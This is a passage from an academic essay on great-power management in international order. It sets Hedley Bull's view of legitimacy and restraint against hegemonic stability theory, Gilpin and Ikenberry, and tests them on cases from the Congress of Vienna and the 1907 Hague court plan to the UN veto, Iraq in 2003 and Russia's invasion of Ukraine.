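Hegemonic stability theory holds that an open and orderly world economy needs a single leading state. It grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973) by the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger. He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the system. A stabiliser would have kept its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, lent abroad when private lending collapsed, and supplied cash in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was unwilling to.

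These services are close to being public goods, meaning benefits that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. If an order is worth *B* to all states together and costs *C* to supply, and the largest state receives a share *s* of the benefit, that state will supply the order alone when *sB* is greater than *C*. With invented values of *B* = 200, *C* = 60 and *s* = 0.4, the largest state gains 80 and pays 60, while the other states receive 120 without contributing. If its share falls to 0.25, it gains only 50 and stops supplying the order, even though the order is still worth more than three times what it costs.

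Acceptance plays no part in this calculation. The theory implies that order will continue as long as the leader gains enough to pay for it, whereas Bull would expect a manager that others did not accept to fail. It also implies, as Bull would have agreed, that order can fail under a leader whom others would happily follow. When Britain left the gold standard in 1931, the Scandinavian countries, Portugal and others tied their currencies to sterling, but their willingness to follow London did not give it the money to rescue the world economy.

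Duncan Snidal, an American political scientist, showed in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that the theory had failed to distinguish two kinds of leader. A benevolent leader provides the order itself and lets smaller states benefit without contributing. A coercive leader makes them contribute, much as a government taxes its citizens. In Snidal's example, a leader that takes 40 from the others leaves them 80 better off than they would be without any order. If it takes 130, they are 10 worse off, but the leader prefers this and the order continues. An order can therefore be stable without benefiting lesser states. Snidal added that states which still benefit after contributing may recognise the leadership as legitimate and so strengthen it. In that case, acceptance results from the benefits and is not a separate foundation of the order.

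He also argued that order could survive the leader's decline. Suppose two large states each receive a quarter of the benefit, or 50. Neither will pay the full cost of 60 alone, but if they split it, each gains 20. If either withdraws, the order collapses, so both have a reason to keep paying. A small group of great powers therefore has a motive to manage order jointly whether or not other states accept it, but only while the group is small enough that each contribution is indispensable.

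Bull's defenders can answer that the calculation assumes all states value the same order and disagree only about who should bear the burden of providing it. A naval patrol that one state values as protection for its shipping may look to its neighbour like preparation for a blockade. Somebody has to decide which order to provide, and lesser states are likely to care whether the leader has the right to decide for them. The theory is strongest for services such as emergency lending, which most recipients want, and weaker for settling wars and borders.

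Robert Gilpin, another American theorist, did give the beliefs of lesser states a role, but he was concerned mainly with their beliefs about power. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) he argued that prestige plays the role in world politics that authority plays inside a state. By prestige he meant a reputation for power, especially military power. Weaker states defer to a prestigious state because they expect to lose if they fight it. Gilpin allowed that useful services and shared values could support a leading state's right to rule, but he thought the right rested chiefly on victory in the last great war. Prestige can also outlast a state's actual power, and he believed that major wars had usually corrected the mismatch.

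If a great power openly breaks a rule and gets its way, its prestige, meaning its reputation for power, should rise while acceptance of it as a rightful manager falls. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia had both effects, in different places. The other governments of the Soviet bloc mostly kept in line, but states and parties within reach of Soviet tanks had a reason to hide what they thought. Albania, which Soviet troops could not easily reach, formally left the Warsaw Pact, and the large Italian Communist Party condemned the invasion.

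### Restraint as a bargain

John Ikenberry, an American scholar of international relations, comes closer to Bull because he also thinks restraint is essential to a lasting order, but he derives it from the leading state's interests. In *After Victory* (2001) he asks what a state should do with its power after winning a major war. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or bind itself through institutions. By binding itself, the winner gives up some freedom, but its advantage will shrink as others recover, and rules made at the peak of its power can protect it afterwards. Weaker states gain limits on the winner's power and some say in how it is used, and in return they cooperate without constant coercion.

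In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry separates a strong version of this argument from a weak one. In the strong version, the United States had tied itself into so many alliances and institutions that it could not get out. In the weak version, a president could try to pull the country out but would not want to, and would suffer for trying. George W. Bush's administration did try, which counts heavily against the strong version. Ikenberry is cautious about the weak version, writing only that the administration "may well have paid a price" and that it retreated in its last years.

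It is hard to say whether the weaker states in this bargain accept the leader's role or merely profit from it, because Ikenberry describes the relationship in both ways. *Crisis of the Old Order*, the first chapter of *Liberal Leviathan*, describes American protection and open markets as "services" that made American leadership acceptable. Weaker states also received regular access to decisions about how the United States used its power. Self-interest alone could explain why they went along with this arrangement. But the chapter also treats leadership as a status that other states grant voluntarily, as people in Thomas Hobbes's political theory hand their power to a sovereign. It calls the recent troubles of the American order a crisis of authority.

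The end of the Cold War offers a partial test, since the Soviet collapse made American protection less valuable in Western Europe and East Asia. States that had cooperated only for protection would have more reason to seek better terms than states that thought American leadership rightful. Ikenberry's own account suggests a good deal of recalculation, since he finds that states still want an open order with rules but want to renegotiate America's place in it. NATO survived and grew, but new members such as Poland had fresh reasons to want protection from Russia. Most of this evidence therefore points to interest. Some acceptance may have grown out of the bargain, consistent with Hurd's account of how orders acquire legitimacy, but Ikenberry's argument does not depend on it.

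Ikenberry and Bull also give different advice about what great powers should put in writing. Bull wanted them to leave the full extent of their privileges unstated. In Ikenberry's account, weaker states fear that a leader will change its mind, so informal good behaviour reassures them less than a treaty or joint command that the leader would find hard to leave. The two positions are compatible if the leader puts its obligations in writing and leaves its privileges unstated. The North Atlantic Treaty, which commits the United States to its allies' defence, is a rough example.

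A harder objection is that breaking the bargain may bring little punishment. Lisa Martin, a political scientist who makes a similar argument, holds that the United States built up a general reputation for playing by the rules and can squander it quickly. In reply, Brooks and Wohlforth cite George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that a state has many separate reputations. Officials at the United Nations knew that the United States was behind on its dues there, officials at NATO knew that it had paid its dues to them, and each group planned accordingly. If reputations are separate, a leading state can bind itself to rules where it needs help and break them elsewhere with little penalty. The objection also applies to Bull's condition that great powers avoid conspicuous disorder, because he assumes that states which witness a breach in one region will trust the offender less in another.

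### Whether the time for management has passed

Bisley raises a different doubt, which would remain even if every great power met Bull's conditions. He argues that the political and social conditions that allow great-power management to produce order have not existed for over a hundred years. The planners of the United Nations believed that cooperation among great powers had kept nineteenth-century Europe peaceful, and that the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had failed because it left this principle out. Bisley thinks they applied a practice suited to aristocratic diplomats in an age of empires to a world of nuclear weapons and newly independent states. The number of people, the links between them and the variety of threats have since grown beyond what any small group of states can manage.

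Bisley also claims less for the consent of lesser states than Bull does. Bisley says they recognise the great powers' special role, sometimes grudgingly, because the arrangement serves their interests in a basic way. This makes acceptance hard to tell apart from self-interest. He quotes the English theorist Martin Wight, who was more sceptical and thought great powers mostly wished "to monopolize the right to create international conflict".

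The Security Council's poor record supports Bisley less than it seems to. The Council often fails because its permanent members disagree, and Bull never claimed that great powers could manage order while working against each other. Cases in which they agreed are better evidence. In November 1990 the Soviet Union voted with the United States to authorise force against Iraq, which had annexed Kuwait, while China abstained, and a broad coalition restored Kuwait's independence within months. Almost every state has also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that the superpowers drafted. Both successes came long after the conditions for management had supposedly vanished. But they involve the old problems of invasion and armament, and Bisley's argument is more persuasive for problems that armies cannot solve.

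*Great power management in international society* treats the same history as one of adaptation. Cui and Buzan ask how the distribution of power and the prevailing ideas of a period help or obstruct great-power management, and how its functions shape the legitimacy it requires. Security now includes matters such as climate change and disease, so lesser states have new reasons to judge whether a great power is useful. A state that could earn acceptance in 1815 by preventing a general war may now have to cut its emissions as well. Cui and Buzan also separate the regional level from the global one. This distinction matters for measuring acceptance because a state may welcome a great power's help with a pandemic but reject its claim to lead the region.

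Climate diplomacy gives some support to each side. In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced targets together, which helped to prepare the Paris Agreement of the following year. This was recognisably joint management. But the Paris Agreement lets every state set its own target, so the great powers direct very little. When the United States left in 2020, no other state followed, which suggests that the agreement did not depend on American leadership, whether or not other states accepted that leadership.

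### Observations that would separate the theories

Most of these theories predict that in ordinary times strong states will lead, weaker ones will mostly go along, and order will hold. Their predictions differ when strength, benefits and acceptance no longer rise and fall together.

| Situation | What Bull's account implies | What a rival account implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser states reject the role, but strength and benefits stay the same | Management fails | Waltz and hegemonic stability theory: management continues |
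| A leading state breaks rules repeatedly | Resistance spreads to its whole role | Legitimacy as a weak constraint: resistance stays with the particular actions |
| Benefits fall, but lesser states still think the role rightful | Cooperation lasts for some time | Bargained restraint: states seek new terms or leave |
| A great power commits a conspicuous breach and succeeds | Other states cooperate less | Gilpin: they defer more |
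| A restrained great power pulls far ahead of the rest | Acceptance can hold | Waltz: other major states balance against it |
| Great powers agree and enjoy wide acceptance | Order improves | Changed conditions: little improvement |

The clearest way to test whether a government cooperates out of acceptance or interest is to see whether it continues when the benefits fall. But a government that keeps cooperating through two lean years may only be waiting for the benefits to return, and a researcher has to rule that out. Stronger evidence would be the government turning down a better offer from a rival, or its officials complying with requests that nobody was checking.

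Compliance alone cannot settle these tests, for the reasons Hurd gives, and other visible signs are ambiguous too. David Lake's measures of hierarchy, for example, include the stationing of American troops, which a state may welcome or merely tolerate. A useful test would compare states that a great power could easily punish with similar states that it could not. If both groups comply to the same degree, fear is unlikely to be the main reason.

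Great powers often lose wars and approval in the same few years, so both Gilpin and Bull can explain the resistance that follows. The timing of that resistance can also help decide between them. If governments started refusing requests after the outrage began but while the great power still looked certain to win, lost acceptance would be the better explanation. If they waited until it was losing, they had probably been deferring to its strength.

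## Historical cases of formal rank

Bull warned that great powers cannot make the full extent of their special position explicit. This is easier to check than his other conditions because claims to superior rank usually appear in texts that other states signed, amended or refused. The great powers made such claims in writing at Vienna in 1814, at The Hague in 1907 and at San Francisco in 1945, with very different results.

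States that object to formal rank usually appeal to sovereign equality, which has several meanings. Viola, Snidal and Zürn (2015), in *Sovereign (In)equality in the Evolution of the International System*, distinguish equality before the law, meaning that courts and rules treat like cases alike, from political equality, meaning that states have equal representation and equal votes in making the rules. A permanent seat or a weighted vote removes political equality but can leave equality before the law intact. The United Nations Charter declares the sovereign equality of all members but gives five of them a veto.

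In *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, the legal scholar Gerry Simpson (2004) traces rank of this kind, which he calls "legalised hegemony", from the Congress of Vienna to the war on terrorism. In such an order, a powerful elite of states treat one another roughly as equals and hold constitutional privileges and duties, and minor powers recognise their superior status "as a political fact". Minor powers can recognise that status without accepting it as a right, so legalised hegemony could rest on acquiescence alone. If it has lasted for two centuries on that basis, Bull either overestimated how much antagonism open rank causes or underestimated how much an order can bear.

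### Vienna and the Concert of Europe

The May 1814 peace treaty with France invited every state that had fought in the war to a general congress at Vienna. A secret article reserved the main territorial decisions to four allies: Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia. In September their ministers drew up a protocol under which they would settle Poland, Germany and Italy among themselves and then inform France and Spain.

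On 30 September the four powers showed the protocol to the French and Spanish representatives, Talleyrand and Pedro Labrador. Talleyrand asked whom the "allies" were still allied against, now that the war was over, and argued that only the whole congress could authorise anyone to decide for Europe. Labrador supported him. The four withdrew the protocol and let the eight signatories of the peace treaty act as a formal steering committee. But the four kept meeting in private, and the full congress never assembled. In January 1815 Austria and Britain made a secret alliance with France against Russian and Prussian claims in Poland and Saxony. France then joined the inner group, and Talleyrand largely stopped arguing for the rights of the other states.

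Spain got no such promotion. Its envoy, Labrador, refused to sign the Final Act of June 1815, chiefly because it gave the duchy of Parma, which a branch of the Spanish royal family claimed, to Napoleon's wife. The settlement operated without Spain until 1817, when Spain acceded after the powers promised that Parma would pass to that branch on her death.

The congress also rejected a formal ranking of states. A committee on diplomatic precedence proposed sorting them into three classes, but the powers could not agree on the classes and instead ranked envoys of the same grade by the date they announced their arrival. Zala cites work by Buzan and George Lawson on a wider change in these years, when governments stopped ranking states by title and began ranking them by capability. The great powers thus gave up a visible ranking of states just as they took control of the major decisions, much as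 Bull would have advised. They did so partly out of tact, but also because the delegates disagreed about where to place the larger republics.

In 1818 the great powers, now including France, promised in writing to discuss the affairs of other states only if those states invited them to and had the right to take part. Austria, Prussia and Russia abandoned this limit two years later at Troppau, in Austrian Silesia, where they claimed a general right to act, by force if necessary, against states whose governments had changed through revolution. Austria soon sent an army into Naples. The strongest objection came from Britain, itself a great power. In a circular printed in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the British government did not agree to the claim and protested against the three powers' interpretation of existing treaties. Britain was prepared to see Austria act in Naples,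 where it thought Austrian interests were at stake, but it opposed the general right, so in this case the written claim divided the great powers more than the invasion did.

Lesser states that objected did worse. After the powers met again at Verona in 1822, four of them pressed Spain to undo its revolution. According to the notes to an edition of William Godwin's Diary, the Spanish government refused their offer of assistance and defended the revolution as a popular return to constitutional monarchy. A French army invaded in April 1823 and restored the king's absolute power.

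Württemberg, a middling kingdom in southern Germany, protested on behalf of lesser states. In January 1823 its foreign minister, Count Wintzingerode, sent his envoys a circular complaining that the great powers had taken over the kind of influence Napoleon had claimed in Europe. The Karlsruher Zeitung, a newspaper in neighbouring Baden, reported that Russia, Austria and Prussia laid their Verona dispatch before the assembly of the German Confederation on 6 February. Württemberg's delegate there, Karl August von Wangenheim, resisted endorsing it. The three courts withdrew their envoys from Stuttgart. Within the year the king had recalled Wangenheim and parted with Wintzingerode, and in 1824 the assembly renewed its restrictive press laws.

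Great-power management survived this open dissent, and no other government came to Württemberg's aid. Bull could answer that his account requires only that enough states accept such management, and that one protest does not show how many others agreed with it. But the other states' silence is hard to interpret, because they had just seen what Württemberg suffered for protesting.

The congresses soon lapsed, mainly because Britain stopped cooperating. A looser Concert of Europe carried on, and it could also override a lesser state. When the Dutch king rejected the great powers' terms for Belgian independence in 1831, France and Britain blockaded his coast and a French army drove his garrison out of Antwerp. He signed in 1839. The great powers of nineteenth-century Europe were thus able and willing to coerce one isolated state, but the congress system ended when one of them withdrew its cooperation.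 Zala places a "golden age" of great-power management in a period when perceptions of which states were great powers were more fluid than standard accounts suggest. That would fit Bull's preference for leaving rank vague, though vagueness and success may only have coincided.

### The court plan of 1907

The Hague peace conferences brought together 26 states in 1899 and 44 in 1907. James (2023) notes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that the conferences gave no state a veto. Viola and colleagues count them among the early attempts at formal cooperation that took sovereign equality seriously.

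At the Second Hague Conference in 1907, the United States, Germany and Britain proposed a standing court of seventeen judges. Each of the eight great powers would always have a judge on it, and the other states would take turns on a fixed schedule. Ruy Barbosa, the jurist who led Brazil's delegation, objected that a state's right to a judge came from its sovereignty and could not vary with the size of its navy. He wanted every state to name a judge and the judges to sit in rotation. Most Latin American delegations and several smaller European ones also disliked the schedule. The sponsors thought a court with a judge from every state would be unworkable. The conference recommended the draft but left the method of choosing judges blank, and the court was never set up.

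Many lesser states at the conference refused written rank on a court for disputes of every kind but could tolerate it on a court for naval captures, where the great powers owned most of the warships. The refusal looks like Bull's best case, since an explicit privilege provoked resistance and the institution failed. But the conference also drafted a convention for an international prize court, which would have heard appeals over merchant ships captured in war, and gave the eight great powers permanent judges there too. Brazil voted against it, but some thirty states signed, about ten of them with a reservation on the choice of judges. The convention never took effect, largely because the British House of Lords rejected the necessary legislation in 1911.

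They also lost little by refusing the general court. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, which the first conference had established, remained available, so they gave up only a possible improvement.

In 1920 the great powers got most of what they wanted from the new Permanent Court of International Justice without having it written into the court's statute. The statute required a judge to win a majority both in the Council of the League of Nations, where great powers had permanent seats, and in its Assembly, where each member had one vote. In practice the great powers that belonged to the League could count on having a judge. By a similar custom, the permanent members of the Security Council later had judges on the International Court of Justice, though China went without one for a long time. Because the privilege was only a custom, other states could withdraw it. Britain gave up its candidate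 in 2017 after failing to win over the General Assembly, and Russia's candidate lost in 2023. Other states accept a privilege more easily when it is left unstated, as Bull thought, but they can also take it away more easily, which gives great powers a reason to want it in writing.

### The veto at San Francisco

In the League, nearly every substantive decision needed unanimity, so every member had a veto. James counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. Japan used its veto to block a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria. Allied leaders concluded that the League had too many vetoes. They also noted that it lacked the United States and had made an enemy of the Soviet Union by expelling it. The change in 1945 therefore took the veto away from everyone except the five permanent members. The sponsoring governments were open about this. According to minutes in U.S.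 State Department records, the Chinese delegation asked that the governments' joint statement say that other Council members would individually have no veto.

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the Security Council's voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, before most states had received an invitation to the San Francisco conference. The Council would have eleven members and decide by seven votes. Those seven had to include all the permanent members on everything except procedure, although a party to a dispute could not vote on its peaceful settlement.

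Scott (2007), in *The Participation of the Australian Government in International Debate on the Composition*, reports that 17 of 44 states offered amendments to this formula. H. V. Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the opposition. He would accept a veto over force and sanctions, where he thought the great powers had to act together, but he wanted to remove it from conciliation. Otherwise, a permanent member could stop the Council from helping to settle a dispute in which it had no part, even if the other ten members and both disputants wanted help. A summary by Australia's Department of External Affairs (1945) describes a second proposal, which would have required only three permanent members to approve a change to the Charter if the Assembly had approved it twice by two-thirds.

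Forde and Evatt (1945) told their government in *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* that fourteen delegations had strongly supported the Australian view of conciliation in committee, while only the four sponsors and five others had opposed it. South Africa and France would accept the Yalta formula to keep the great powers united, though South Africa said it was not accepting the formula on its merits. A subcommittee then sent the sponsors more than twenty questions about what the veto covered. According to *Time* magazine, the United States, Britain, China and France wanted to issue an interpretation that went a little way towards meeting the objections, but the Soviet Union held to the text.

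In their reply of 7 June, the sponsors promised that no permanent member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. They kept the veto over whatever the Council did next, because even a mild step might start a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement. By the time of the vote, Scott writes, the great powers had made it clear that the choice was between a United Nations with the veto and no United Nations. *Great Powers in the Changing International Order* recounts that an American senator tore up a draft of the Charter to make the point. The threat was easy to believe because the Senate had kept the United States out of the League.

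Evatt expected his amendment to lose. On 11 June, the day before the committee voted, Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, told Australia's acting prime minister that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". Ten states supported the amendment, 20 opposed it and 15 abstained. Evatt (1945), in a second cable also titled *Evatt to Chifley*, added that five were absent. The amendment needed two-thirds of the votes cast and won one third. Only six of the fourteen delegations that had backed him in May voted with him. Belgium and Canada were among those that abstained. Evatt called the result "remarkable evidence of general approval", which overstated support for a motion that lost by two to one, but the drop from fourteen to six does suggest that several governments' votes did not reflect their views.

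Evatt had promised to protest to the end without endangering the Charter, and his government was anxious to avoid a deadlock. The objectors had gained enough elsewhere to make signing worthwhile. By Evatt's own count in *Evatt to Makin* (1945), 26 of Australia's 38 amendments had been adopted, accepted in principle or made unnecessary. The Assembly had won a wide right of discussion. The Charter also put a review conference on the Assembly's agenda for 1955 if none had met by then, which Scott says was mainly meant to appease states unhappy with the voting rule. Any Charter amendment would still need the agreement of all five permanent members.

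Evatt accepted a privilege for the great powers in decisions about force, and so apparently did most of his supporters, but he acquiesced in the veto over conciliation because he wanted the rest of the Charter. Counting the states that signed would not show this difference, since the same governments accepted one part of the rule and acquiesced in another.

James thinks that how many states would have a veto, which states they would be, and what the veto would cover were still open until the last few days of the conference. Evatt went further on the scope, telling Australia's representative in London in July that a firm front would have brought the Soviet Union almost all the way to his position, as it had given way on the Assembly's right to discuss (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Bruce*). If he was right, the threat to abandon the United Nations was partly a bluff, and the lesser states conceded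 more than they had to. But Evatt had lost the argument and had a motive to think it could have been won, so his opinion alone does not settle the matter.

### Whether the veto refutes Bull

At the 1945 San Francisco conference, the great powers wrote their rank into law in front of fifty delegations, despite open objections. The resulting organisation, the United Nations, has lasted for more than eighty years, which shows that formal rank is possible.

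However, Bull ruled out only a "full" statement of the great powers' position, and the Charter does omit much of it. It lets the permanent members block decisions but not issue orders. To pass anything in 1945, they needed votes from at least two of the six elected members, and since 1965 they have needed at least four of ten. No article mentions spheres of influence, and regional organisations need the Council's authorisation before they use force. The sponsors also avoided describing themselves as superior. According to *The 1945 San Francisco UNCIO Conference*, President Truman told the closing session that it would be a betrayal to use the new organisation for the advantage of "any small group of nations".

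This defence can be stretched too far. Great powers will never list all their privileges, so if any omission is enough to defend Bull's claim, no treaty could count against it. The veto also made a very large privilege explicit. Every delegate could see that the Council would never enforce anything against a permanent member, or against a friend that member chose to protect. That immunity is more valuable than many of the rights left unstated, and lesser states tolerated having it written down.

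The pattern of objections suggests a better version of Bull's claim, which is that explicit rank seems to cause less antagonism when it is tied to a particular task that the great powers are needed for. At San Francisco, most critics conceded the veto where the great powers would have to do the fighting but attacked it in other cases. The Hague delegates made a similar distinction between the prize court and the general court. At Troppau, Britain had likewise tolerated an Austrian intervention but rejected a general right to intervene. The weighted votes of the International Monetary Fund, which Viola and colleagues give as another example of formal inequality, also fit this pattern, since they rise with what a country pays in and nearly every state has joined.

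Alternatively, lesser states may sign whatever is too risky to reject, whether or not it explicitly mentions rank. In 1907 the objectors could refuse the court and keep what they had, but in 1945 they risked losing the whole organisation at the end of a world war. This explains the two outcomes more simply than Bull does, though it does not explain why the critics attacked some privileges and left others alone.

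### The Council since 1945

The Soviet Union cast the first veto in February 1946, and objections to the veto resumed at once. That December the General Assembly voted 36 to 6, with 9 abstentions, to ask the permanent members to make every effort to keep the veto from obstructing peaceful settlement. In the same debates several Spanish-American delegates resented the suggestion that they had abstained at San Francisco under pressure, which casts some doubt on Evatt's account. The American delegate replied to critics that the veto gave the great powers a special responsibility to reach agreement.

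Scott shows how the dispute then became a Cold War quarrel. The United States could usually assemble enough votes to defeat a proposal without a veto, so it was free to criticise the Soviet Union for using one. By 1949 four of the five permanent members were sponsoring a list of decisions that they might refrain from vetoing. The Soviet Union regarded any weakening of the veto as an attack on the United Nations itself. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold the promised review conference "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to choose the date, but the committee never chose one.

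Lesser states had more success with the elected seats. Under an informal agreement of 1946, Latin America had two of the six, while Africa had to share one with the Middle East and most of Asia had none of its own. United Nations membership grew from 51 to 111 by 1963, mainly through decolonisation. The new members could block the two-thirds majority that important resolutions needed, and they began to compete for seats that other regions regarded as theirs. In December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all five permanent members had ratified the change by the end of August 1965.

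The permanent members accepted a larger Security Council because resistance had become inconvenient. Scott finds that American officials supported enlargement in public while hoping for an impasse. They came to think that without new seats the African and Asian states would take Western and Latin American ones, and that opposing expansion would be bad politics. Self-interest explains most of this, but opposition was bad politics only because the new states' opinion had started to matter. Enlargement left the veto unchanged but let elected members carry procedural decisions on their own. Nine of the ten can now do so even if every permanent member objects, whereas the earlier six could never reach the seven votes required.

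In April 2022, two months after Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein without a vote. The Assembly's president must now call a debate within ten working days of any veto, and the state that cast it is invited to speak first. The United States, Britain and France were among the co-sponsors. The first debate followed in June, after China and Russia had vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. The permanent members keep their veto, but the Assembly must examine each use of it in public. They have continued to use it, including Russia over Ukraine and the United States over Gaza.

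In October 2026 the Council still had fifteen members, including the same five permanent ones. Governments have negotiated over reform since 2009 without producing an amendment. At a summit in September 2024 they agreed to treat Africa's lack of a permanent seat as a priority, and the United States said it would support two permanent African seats without a veto. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have long campaigned together for permanent seats. Italy, Pakistan and other regional rivals oppose new permanent members and prefer more elected ones.

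This deadlock supports Bull more than the founding of the Council does. States that tolerate the five existing permanent seats have resisted every attempt to add a sixth, and the candidates' neighbours have resisted most strongly. The deadlock is partly legal, because an amendment needs the support of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Council, which makes change difficult. But the candidates have not even won the support of two-thirds of the members.

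The African Union's position on the Security Council veto, adopted in 2005, shows how hard it is to tell whether lesser states accept the veto. Its members oppose the veto in principle but hold that, as long as it exists, new permanent members should have it too. A government that asks for a share in a privilege might consider the privilege rightful, or it might equally consider it unjust but not want to go without it while others have it.

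### Limits of the cases

Four or five episodes in two centuries are not enough to separate the possible causes, because too many things changed together. San Francisco differed from The Hague in how explicit the privilege was, what the institution was for, how united the great powers were, and the consequences of refusing. A convincing test would need two conferences that differed only in how openly the great powers stated their rank. The prize court and the general court of 1907 come closest, because the same states negotiated both in the same city that summer, but the two courts dealt with different kinds of dispute.

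These cases are also famous because people quarrelled in them. A privilege that nobody challenged, or that the great powers abandoned before anyone could object, is much less likely to appear in history books. If a historian collects the known disputes over formal rank and finds that formal rank causes disputes, the finding results from how the cases were chosen. The International Monetary Fund is a useful case partly because its unequal votes caused less conflict at the start.

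The evidence is weakest on motives. Barbosa spoke for the equality of all states, but Brazil's foreign minister seems to have looked first for a formula that would give Brazil a permanent judge as well. Evatt spoke for small nations while raising Australia's standing, and Scott quotes a contemporary's remark that Evatt enjoyed annoying the British. Confidential cables are better evidence than speeches, and Evatt's prediction that states would yield under pressure is valuable because he made it privately and before the vote. But he was a minister accounting to his own government for a defeat he could see coming. The governments that changed their position between May and June 1945 left much less explanation in these records, though their reasons would be more useful than Evatt's for understanding acceptance.

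## Historical cases of restraint and just change

Restraint and just change leave less of a written record than claims to formal rank. Most of the evidence comes from how lesser states respond after a great power commits a breach or refuses a demand. They may deny troops passage, withhold money, look for other partners, or carry on much as before.

### Bull's charges against the superpowers

In *The Great Irresponsibles?* (1980), published three years after *The Anarchical Society*, Bull doubted that the great powers of his day could meet his conditions. He argued that a great power that neglects its special duties should not count on other states to grant it special rights. Gaskarth (2017), in *Rising Powers, Responsibility, and International Society*, treats those duties as what the great powers must do in return for their position.

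Stanley Hoffmann summarised Bull's criticisms of the two superpowers in *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986). Bull thought both instinctively believed that their virtuous intentions made their superior power unthreatening. He also thought both depended too little on the world economy and suffered from the self-absorption of very large societies. In his view, the United States also had a peculiar past and a habit of preaching its own vision to others.

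These charges concern character and circumstance more than particular acts, and help explain why a great power might neglect Bull's conditions. A government sure of its own good intentions will not see why others want it to hold back. If it also needs little from other states, it loses little when they withdraw their goodwill. Bull concluded that neither superpower could claim to be a trustee for mankind, and he put his hopes in a Western Europe with its own defences. Hoffmann thought the Europeans lacked the capacity and the will for that role.

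The essay also creates a difficulty for Bull because, as Gaskarth points out, great powers regularly fail to act responsibly, yet international society still exists. Bull can answer that irresponsible great powers damage their ability to manage order without destroying the society itself. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which began a few months before the essay appeared, gives this answer only modest support. In January 1980 the General Assembly voted 104 to 18, with 18 abstentions, to call for foreign troops to leave. Soviet troops stayed for nine years, and Argentina sold the Soviet Union much of the grain that the United States had begun to withhold. Afghan fighters with foreign weapons did far more than the vote to make the occupation expensive.

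### Iraq in 2003

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003 after failing to find enough support in the Security Council for a resolution authorising force. Several of the elected members who would not commit their votes had good reason to please Washington. Chile, for example, was waiting for the United States to sign a trade agreement. The United States signed it three months after the invasion, so Chile's penalty for refusing was small.

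Turkey's refusal mattered more to the war itself. American commanders wanted to send the 4th Infantry Division into northern Iraq from Turkey while the main force advanced from Kuwait. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted on a motion to admit some 62,000 American troops. The motion won 264 votes, with 250 against and 19 abstentions, but fell three votes short of the required majority of members present. The American government had offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants and much more in loans.

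The ships carrying the division's equipment were already off the Turkish coast and had to sail through the Suez Canal and around Arabia to Kuwait. The division entered Iraq only in mid-April, after Baghdad had fallen. About a thousand American paratroopers dropped into the north in its place and fought alongside special forces and Kurdish militias. The invasion went ahead on time and overthrew the Iraqi government in three weeks.

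Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, argued two years later that a northern front would have captured or killed more of the old regime's supporters and left a weaker insurgency. He had an obvious interest in blaming Turkey for an occupation that was going badly. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion, wrote that the waiting ships had helped to hold Iraqi divisions in the north. Turkey's refusal therefore hurt the American war effort, but it is hard to measure how much.

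It is also unclear how far the Turkish vote expressed a view about America's rights. Opinion polls showed overwhelming opposition to the war, but Turkish politicians also feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border. Turkey opened its airspace to American aircraft within three weeks and remained in NATO. This looks like what Brooks and Wohlforth call a specific cost, since Turkey resisted one action but kept the wider relationship in place.

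The lack of acceptance by other states did not stop the United States from invading Iraq in 2003, but it made managing the country afterwards much more expensive. In May 2003 the Security Council recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers and lifted sanctions on Iraq by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent. Other governments tolerated the occupation, but few wanted to contribute to it. In July India declined to send a division of about 17,000 soldiers without an explicit United Nations mandate. Allies had paid about $54 billion of the $61 billion that the 1991 war against Iraq cost the United States, but they made no comparable contribution after 2003.

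Distrust may also have affected later crises. Gaskarth finds it understandable that China hesitated to condemn the Syrian government after 2011, since earlier Council resolutions on Iraq and Libya had led to military force and regime change. One contributor to *Contemporary Great Power Relations* argues that Russia, China and others are tired of Western double standards and now refuse to be shamed into agreement. However, Russia and China had let the Council authorise force in Libya in March 2011, eight years after the invasion of Iraq. They vetoed resolutions on Syria after NATO's campaign in Libya had led to the overthrow of its government.

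The states that blocked action on Syria were themselves great powers. Brazil and India shared China's worries about Western intervention, but Gaskarth reports that they abstained on or voted for the resolutions that China vetoed. The evidence from Syria therefore concerns the great powers' acceptance of one another more than their acceptance by lesser states.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In February 2022 Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, launched a full-scale invasion to conquer Ukraine, a neighbour whose borders it had promised to respect. This was about as conspicuous a breach of restraint as a great power could commit. On 2 March the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia.

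The General Assembly majority against Russia's invasion of Ukraine shrank when condemnation carried a penalty. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Economic sanctions came almost entirely from Europe, North America and American allies in Asia and the Pacific. India bought about 2 per cent of its imported crude oil from Russia before the war and more than a third by 2023. Brazil, which had voted to condemn the invasion, kept importing Russian fertiliser and became a large buyer of Russian diesel.

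Russia lost influence among its neighbours, where it had claimed a special role. Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of staying out of alliances and joined NATO. In June 2022 Kazakhstan's president, whom Russian-led troops had helped keep in power that January, said on stage with Vladimir Putin that his country would not recognise the breakaway territories in eastern Ukraine. Armenia froze its participation in Russia's military alliance in 2024.

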